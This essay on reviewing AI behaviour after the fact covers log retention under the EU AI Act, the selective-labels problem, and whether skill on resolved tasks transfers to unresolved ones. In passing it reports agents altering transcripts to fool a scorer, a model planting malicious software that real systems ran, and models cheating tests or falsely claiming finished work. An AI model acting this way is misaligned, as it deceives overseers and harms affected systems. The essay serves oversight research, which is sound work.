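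The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically (Article 12). The companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). These duties were postponed and will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own safety rules.

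Records kept for six months would still have existed when Anthropic found its April incident in July and when OpenAI found the June access in September. But six months is short for a review that is still uncovering incidents from many months earlier, and far too short for one that depends on tools that don't exist yet. The retention duties, like the EU's duty to report serious incidents, also don't cover research and testing before a system reaches the market. A developer that can't keep everything could keep full records for high-risk work and a random sample of the rest, so that later reviewers can at least estimate what the discarded records contained.

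### If a system expects to be reviewed

The prospect of later review might make an AI system behave better from the start. Suppose a shortcut earns a system 1 point and getting caught carries a penalty of 5. If reviewers catch half of all shortcuts, the average penalty is 2.5, so the system does better by being honest. But if the system can falsify its records and lower the chance of getting caught to 10%, the average penalty falls to 0.5 and the shortcut is worthwhile again.

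The agents in the July test believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. METR found that this belief led many of them to look for ways to alter the transcripts, but it doesn't seem to have deterred them from cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up the check they feared. The agents' behaviour shows that expecting a review can encourage concealment. It doesn't show how they would have responded to a later human investigation, because in the cases METR saw, they wanted to trick the scorer and not human readers.

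The agents were much less interested in hiding their written reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If developers used late reviews to penalise whatever looked bad in the reasoning, later models could learn to write reasoning that looks innocent, and reviewers would lose one of their best sources of evidence. Developers can avoid this by basing any training penalties on what the model did, and using its reasoning to investigate and to fix test environments.

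It is also unclear what a penalty means for a model that may be out of service by the time of the review. Retraining changes a later version, so the prospect of review can influence the version that misbehaved only if earlier training has made its behavior sensitive to what reviewers would find.

People and companies are easier to deter because they are still there when the review happens. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to records of flagged behaviour and of changes to training. OpenAI may remove confidential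 information from Apollo's reports but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

Companies that expect reviews can also keep fewer records, since a record that helps a safety researcher may also help someone who is suing them. Legal minimums for retention would limit this. OpenAI lets each affected organisation decide whether and when to make an incident public. thezvi cites a critic who points out that other reporting systems, including those for computer security, instead allow a delay of at most 90 days.

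In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude put malicious software on a public website for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. A review that starts weeks later can't undo that, but it can stop ongoing harm, because an organisation that learns of an intrusion can fix the weakness that let the model in. The hosting sites removed most of the 53 leaked images after OpenAI contacted them, although some stayed online for a while.

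## Does success on tasks that resolve carry over to tasks that do not?

Even after a thorough review of old records, it remains unknown whether many outputs were correct. For those, a developer can only infer from the model's success on resolved cases that it is probably right. That inference may hold for many kinds of task, but the resolved cases can't establish it by themselves.

### The range without assumptions

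If 200 of a model's 1,000 outputs resolve and 180 of those are right, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 18% to 98%, depending on the other 800. More generally, if a share s of the outputs resolves and a share a of those is right, overall accuracy lies between

sa and sa + (1 − s)

The range is 1 − s wide, the share that never resolved, which is 80 percentage points here. A better record on the resolved cases moves the whole range up but doesn't narrow it. Collecting more outputs doesn't narrow it either if the same share resolves. A million outputs, with 200,000 resolved and 180,000 of those right, would still leave a range of 18% to 98%.

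### Bail decisions

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which true outcomes are known only for cases that some earlier choice or circumstance made observable. They often study it through bail decisions, where a judge jails or releases a defendant before trial, partly by predicting what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) notes that judges make millions of these decisions a year, which should give an algorithm plenty of data. However, the data record crimes only by released defendants. If the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, nobody can tell whether that would have been a mistake.

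The released defendants are also unlikely to be typical. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that judges probably use information that the records don't fully capture. Two defendants may have identical files, but the judge releases only the one whose employer came to the hearing to vouch for him. If such details help predict risk, an algorithm that learns from released defendants will underestimate the danger of releasing the others.

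*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposes a partial solution called *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 70 of 100, of whom 11 commit a crime. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and use the algorithm to remove the 20 it rates most dangerous. The remaining 70 were all released, so the researchers know their outcomes. If seven of them committed a crime, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison leaves out the ten defendants whom the lenient judge jailed.

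AI developers could copy this design where tests are expensive. A laboratory might randomly assign a model's proposed experiments to several reviewers, some of whom approve far more than others. Results from the experiments that lenient reviewers approve would show what happens to the sort of proposal that strict reviewers reject. Proposals that nobody approves, or that nobody knows how to test, would still have no results.

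The problem is worst for systems that depart furthest from existing practice. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve. The outcomes of the system's choices are therefore known where people made the same choices, but not where it chooses differently, and those different choices are the main reason to want the system.

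### Assumptions that narrow the range

The usual way to get from a range to a single estimate is to assume that resolved and unresolved cases with the same recorded features are equally likely to be right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) combines an assumption of this kind with *strict overlap*, which requires every kind of case to have a real chance of getting a label. Suppose the 1,000 outputs divide like this:

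| Kind of output | Number | Resolved | Right among the resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 180 | 171 (95%) |
| Hard | 400 | 20 | 9 (45%) |

Accuracy on the resolved outputs is 90%, mostly because easy outputs resolve more often. Weighting the accuracy on easy and hard outputs by their shares of all outputs gives 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 75%. If none of the hard outputs had resolved, overlap would fail and the estimate would again be a range, from 57% to 97%.

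Overlap always fails for tasks that never resolve. It also fails for some bail cases, because the law can make a defendant ineligible for release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that ordinary corrections are therefore unsuitable and suggests using experts' knowledge to fill in some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this as assuming that the outcome would have been bad if several decision-makers consistently tend to reject a case. This is reasonable when experienced judges all think a defendant is dangerous, but it gives little help with unsupervisable inputs, where experts can all agree and be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the aether.

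A developer might instead assume that the model is no better on unresolved outputs than on resolved ones, and at most 20 percentage points worse. In the example, overall accuracy would then lie between 74% and 90%, a much more useful range, but the data don't justify choosing 20 points over 50. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) raises the same objection to methods for filling in missing outcomes, which all depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

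### Training proxies and true tasks

Choosing a figure such as 20 points requires a judgment about how well an AI system's skills transfer from one kind of task to another. Bowkis and colleagues discuss this for alignment research, where developers might want AI agents to do work that people can't reliably judge. They call that work the *true task*. A *training proxy* is a related task that is easier to train for.

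In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. The predictions resolve as soon as someone runs the evaluations. Running the new experiment would not show whether its design works, because a model could pass either by being honest or by hiding its dishonesty well.

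There are good reasons to expect some transfer. Both tasks involve predicting how models behave, and an agent that predicts evaluation results accurately may have learned what drives that behaviour. But suppose all the existing evaluations test models only on facts that are easy to look up. An agent could predict every result correctly while knowing nothing about how models behave when a lie would be hard to detect, and it might design an experiment that also leaves out such cases. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the proxy is no better than the evaluations it comes from.

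Nobody can measure the transfer directly, because that requires a reliable score on the true task. If developers had one, they could train on it and wouldn't need the proxy. A longer record of successful predictions doesn't help, for the same reason that more resolved outputs didn't narrow the earlier range. Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about inputs that change between training and use, because developers can keep training on new data. Continued training can keep an agent good at predicting evaluation results, but it can't show whether predicting them was the right task to train on.

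They see two ways forward. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict when a proxy will work, for which they cite Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Researchers would study transfer on tasks that have answers and build a theory that also covers tasks without them. The other is to get better at evaluating the true task, perhaps by splitting it into parts that people can judge. Some parts would still be hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model is to a real one.

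Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing different proxies on research problems that people solved after a model's knowledge cutoff. Researchers could train one copy of a model to predict experimental results and another to find errors in papers, then see which copy does better on the solved problems. If one copy clearly did better, its proxy would be a safer choice than an untested one, but it could still fail on unsolved problems, which are probably harder to judge.

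### The case for broad transfer

In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the optimistic case by comparing today's reinforcement learning with early language models. GPT-1, trained on a narrow set of texts, generalised poorly to other kinds of writing, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, generalised much better. Models like GPT-2 could even continue an unfamiliar list of house sizes and prices by roughly fitting a line to it. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks, and that developers don't need to train a model on every skill they want it to have.

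Patel objected that Amodei's emphasis on verifiable tasks suggested a lack of faith in generalisation. Amodei replied that he already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He was about 90% confident of reaching a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and the little fundamental doubt he had was about tasks that are hard to verify. If he is wrong, he expects models to do all the verifiable tasks and many but not all of the others.

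People manage long projects without having trained on the outcomes of hundreds of similar ones, which is some evidence that success can carry over. The engineers behind the first moon landing in 1969, for example, relied on general skills they had learned from shorter tasks. If people can do this, there is no obvious reason why AI systems can't.

A moon landing visibly succeeds or fails, and its engineers could test most of the parts beforehand, so it is evidence only of transfer from short tasks to a long task that resolves. Amodei's examples of unverifiable tasks are planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel. They have the same limitation, because the mission would arrive or not, other laboratories could try to repeat the discovery, and readers could judge the novel. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can give reliable feedback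 on writing even though it has no clear criteria. They think models write well because developers trained them on similar tasks with that feedback, so good writing isn't evidence of transfer to tasks that people misjudge.

A model could also have the necessary skill and not use it, because training on tasks that never resolve mostly rewards answers that look right. Bowkis and colleagues cite examples from Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of models overselling incomplete work, and say this behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts.

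Impossible tasks are useful stand-ins for tasks that never resolve because a model can't earn approval by solving them, and the person who set them knows that the right answer is to give up. These results show that skill at ordinary programming doesn't guarantee honest reports when a task goes badly. They don't show that transfer fails in general, and better training might well remove this fault.

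### A test by time to resolution

Researchers could test part of the disagreement with questions that resolve at different speeds. They would train a model only on questions that resolve within a month, test it on questions that take six months or two years, and plot its accuracy against time to resolution.

The fast-resolving and slow-resolving questions should differ as little as possible in anything but the time they take to resolve. Many fast-resolving questions are about sport or share prices, while many slow ones are about policy, so lower accuracy on the slow ones could come from the change of subject. Researchers can avoid this by asking about the same quantity at several dates, such as the unemployment rate in one month, six months and two years.

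Raw accuracy isn't enough to show that training carries over either, because the distant future is harder for anyone to predict. A fair comparison should include the same model before the extra training and a copy trained on outcomes at the longer horizon. The copy serves as a ceiling, similar to the one Burns and colleagues used to measure weak-to-strong generalization. The table uses invented Brier scores to show how the results might look.

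| Time to resolution | Before training | Trained on outcomes within a month | Trained at the tested horizon | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 100% |
| 6 months | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 60% |
| 2 years | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 25% |

Here the short-term training always helps, but most of the benefit is gone by two years. If the last column stayed near 100%, the skill would have transferred fully across that range.

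The two-year row would take four years to fill, because the copy trained at that horizon needs two years for its training outcomes to arrive and another two for its test questions to resolve. Researchers could run the whole test as a backtest, but only on a model with a knowledge cutoff at least four years old. Such a model would be much weaker than current ones and might transfer skills differently.

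### Evidence from shorter and longer horizons

Existing studies cover parts of this test, and several give reasons to expect the curve to slope. The simplest studies plot accuracy against lead time without controlling what the model trained on. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that both language models and prediction markets generally forecast better as the resolution time approached, because more information became available. Some models beat the market at longer lead times, but the market was more accurate near resolution because it reacted to news faster. The models' scores alone would therefore make them look worst at long lead times, where they compared best with the market.

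Accuracy can also decline over calendar months for reasons other than having to predict further ahead. Chandak and colleagues split their 302 test questions by month of resolution and found that their models gradually got worse from May to August 2025. But for every question, the models could read news published until a month before it resolved, so the August questions didn't require looking further ahead than the May ones. The models probably got worse because their background knowledge was getting out of date. The August result also comes from only 47 questions.

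Comparing several models can show whether skill at short range predicts skill at long range. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports these scores, where higher is better:

| Model | Short horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast prices | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| 30-billion-parameter model trained to forecast prices | 56.4 | 52.3 |
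| GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The larger trained model beat GLM-5.3 by 7.5 points on short horizons but lost to it by 5.1 points on long ones. Anyone choosing between the two by their short-term records would have chosen the worse long-term forecaster. Paleka and colleagues had warned that models that do well at short-range forecasting may not do well at long range.

A mathematical result explains one way this can happen. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict a physical system one step at a time and feed each prediction into the next. It proves that solutions learned on long horizons also work well on short ones, while solutions learned on short horizons predict worse at long range. Suppose a model of a savings account estimates the interest rate at 2.1% instead of 2%. Its forecast is off by only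 about 0.1% after one year, so training on one-year forecasts hardly corrects the mistake, even though the forecast is off by about 10% after 100 years.

Training on long horizons from the start would avoid this, but Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues also prove that it makes the loss landscape rougher, meaning that small changes to the model's parameters can change its error sharply, which makes good parameters harder to find. A language model judging a policy doesn't normally simulate the world step by step, so the proof is only suggestive for such tasks.

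Transfer can also fail when tasks get longer, even with no wait for the result. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small language model trained on four-step workflows completed all 20 test workflows of that length, but only five of 20 with eight steps and none of 20 with 16. A copy trained on 16-step workflows completed 17 of 20, so a model of that size could learn the longer task, but training on four-step workflows wasn't enough.

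A constant chance of error at each step can't easily explain the failure, because a 25% success rate over eight steps would then imply about 50% over four, and the model never failed at four. The problem must have arisen specifically beyond the length it had practised. Larger models completed every workflow when trained at the matching length, but the study didn't measure how well they handled long workflows after training on short ones, and they might do much better.

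In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on choices between options that look equally reasonable at the time. They searched records of AI agents' programming and research work for *decision forks*, points where an agent had two options and the later work showed which was better. The tested model saw the record up to the fork and chose an option. Two human reviewers who had seen the outcomes checked 100 questions, and they agreed with the label for the better option in 170 of their 172 clear verdicts.

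Each model answered every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Fourteen models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible at the fork, but only 21.0% when the deciding evidence came from substantial later work. More reasoning barely changed the results. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning setting from lowest to highest lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points.

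Of these results, this is the closest to a curve by time to resolution, although it measures the amount of work between a decision and the evidence, not the number of days. It probably exaggerates the decline. Some questions come from points where an agent had made a wrong choice, so they are harder than typical decisions. Luck may also have influenced some outcomes, in which case even an ideal judge would get some questions wrong. A model that always favours the option in the same position scores zero, so a score below 25% doesn't mean that models are worse than guessing.

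Success on checkable tasks was only a rough guide to how well models chose at decision forks. The four models with the highest scores on SWE-bench Verified were within four points of each other there, but 10.7 points apart on decision forks. But the skill could be trained. Pan and colleagues had a teacher model explain the right choice after seeing the outcome, then trained a student model on its reasoning. The student made better choices on unseen tasks and completed more new programming tasks. The skill did transfer between tasks, but all of those tasks had outcomes.

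### What a flat curve would leave open

If the full test showed a flat curve, meaning that training on one-month outcomes helped just as much at two years, it would remove the worry that skill fades as forecasts reach further ahead. Forecasts on many slow questions, such as those about 2036, would then deserve more trust than they do now.

Tasks that never resolve differ from slow ones in what a language model can learn about them from human writing. Outcomes correct some of the errors in that writing. When a confident economic forecast fails, people write about the failure, and the model can learn from their accounts as well as from the forecast. But a popular mistake about an untestable claim can go uncorrected for decades, and the model learns the mistake too. Training a forecaster on outcomes can't remove such mistakes if none of the outcomes bear on them.

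Tasks that do not resolve may also have less well-defined right answers. The unemployment rate two years from now will be a published number, but whether a research agenda is sound depends partly on what people mean by "sound" and how they weigh different kinds of evidence. A model could predict events very well, and be well calibrated on other questions with known answers, but still weigh that evidence badly.

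Researchers can get slightly closer by recording a model's answers to questions that seem impossible to settle and scoring the few that unexpectedly get settled. DNA tests, for instance, have resolved disputes that earlier historians could only argue about. These cases would be rare and untypical, since something made them easier to settle than the rest. But nobody would have chosen them because they resolve quickly, and a model couldn't easily have predicted that anyone would score its answers.

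### When the model has been replaced

Any record of resolved cases applies to the model that produced it. Suppose a developer releases a new version every two months, and outcomes take six months. Forecasts that version 1 makes in January resolve in July, just as version 4 comes out. To decide how far to trust version 4, the developer has to generalize from version 1's record to a different model as well as to different tasks. Paleka and colleagues note that backtesting may become impossible if developers start updating models' knowledge continuously. That would also remove the quickest way to give a new version its own record.

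Pooling the records of several versions helps, but only up to a point. Suppose each of K past versions has n resolved outputs, the average error rate is p, and the versions' true error rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of τ. If the next version is another draw from the same spread, the variance of a prediction for its error rate is roughly

τ² + τ²/K + p(1 − p)/(Kn)

The first term is how far the next version differs from the average, and past data cannot reduce it. The middle term comes from having seen only a few versions. The last term is sampling noise, which shrinks with every resolved output. With an average error rate of 20%, the 95% margins are as follows.

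| Past records | If every version has the same error rate | If error rates vary with τ = 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 version, 100 outputs | ±7.8 points | ±13.6 points |
| 5 versions, 100 outputs each | ±3.5 points | ±9.3 points |
| 5 versions, 10,000 outputs each | ±0.4 points | ±8.6 points |
| 50 versions, 100 outputs each | ±1.1 points | ±8.0 points |

With five model versions that differ from one another, collecting a hundred times as many outputs narrows the margin only from 9.3 points to 8.6. Treating all the outputs as coming from one model would give a margin of 0.4 points, which is far too narrow for predicting how the next release will do.

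The developer also has to estimate τ. With 100 outputs per version and a 20% error rate, chance would make the observed rates vary by about four percentage points even if the versions were identical. The developer therefore needs many versions, or many outputs from each, to tell real variation from noise.

The formula assumes that versions differ at random, but they usually improve. Fitting a trend can account for steady progress, but a change in training methods can break the trend in either direction. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, ranked patients far better than its first, so hospitals that relied on the first model's record would have trusted the second too little. Trusting a new version too much is more dangerous. It may have a lower error rate overall and still fail in a way that none of its predecessors did, so their records would contain no sign of the problem.

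A developer could keep using an older version for high-risk work because its outputs have had time to resolve. The developer would give up some capability but have a track record for the model in use. This is worthwhile only if the work resembles the cases that resolved, because keeping the older version does not reduce uncertainty about outputs that never resolve.
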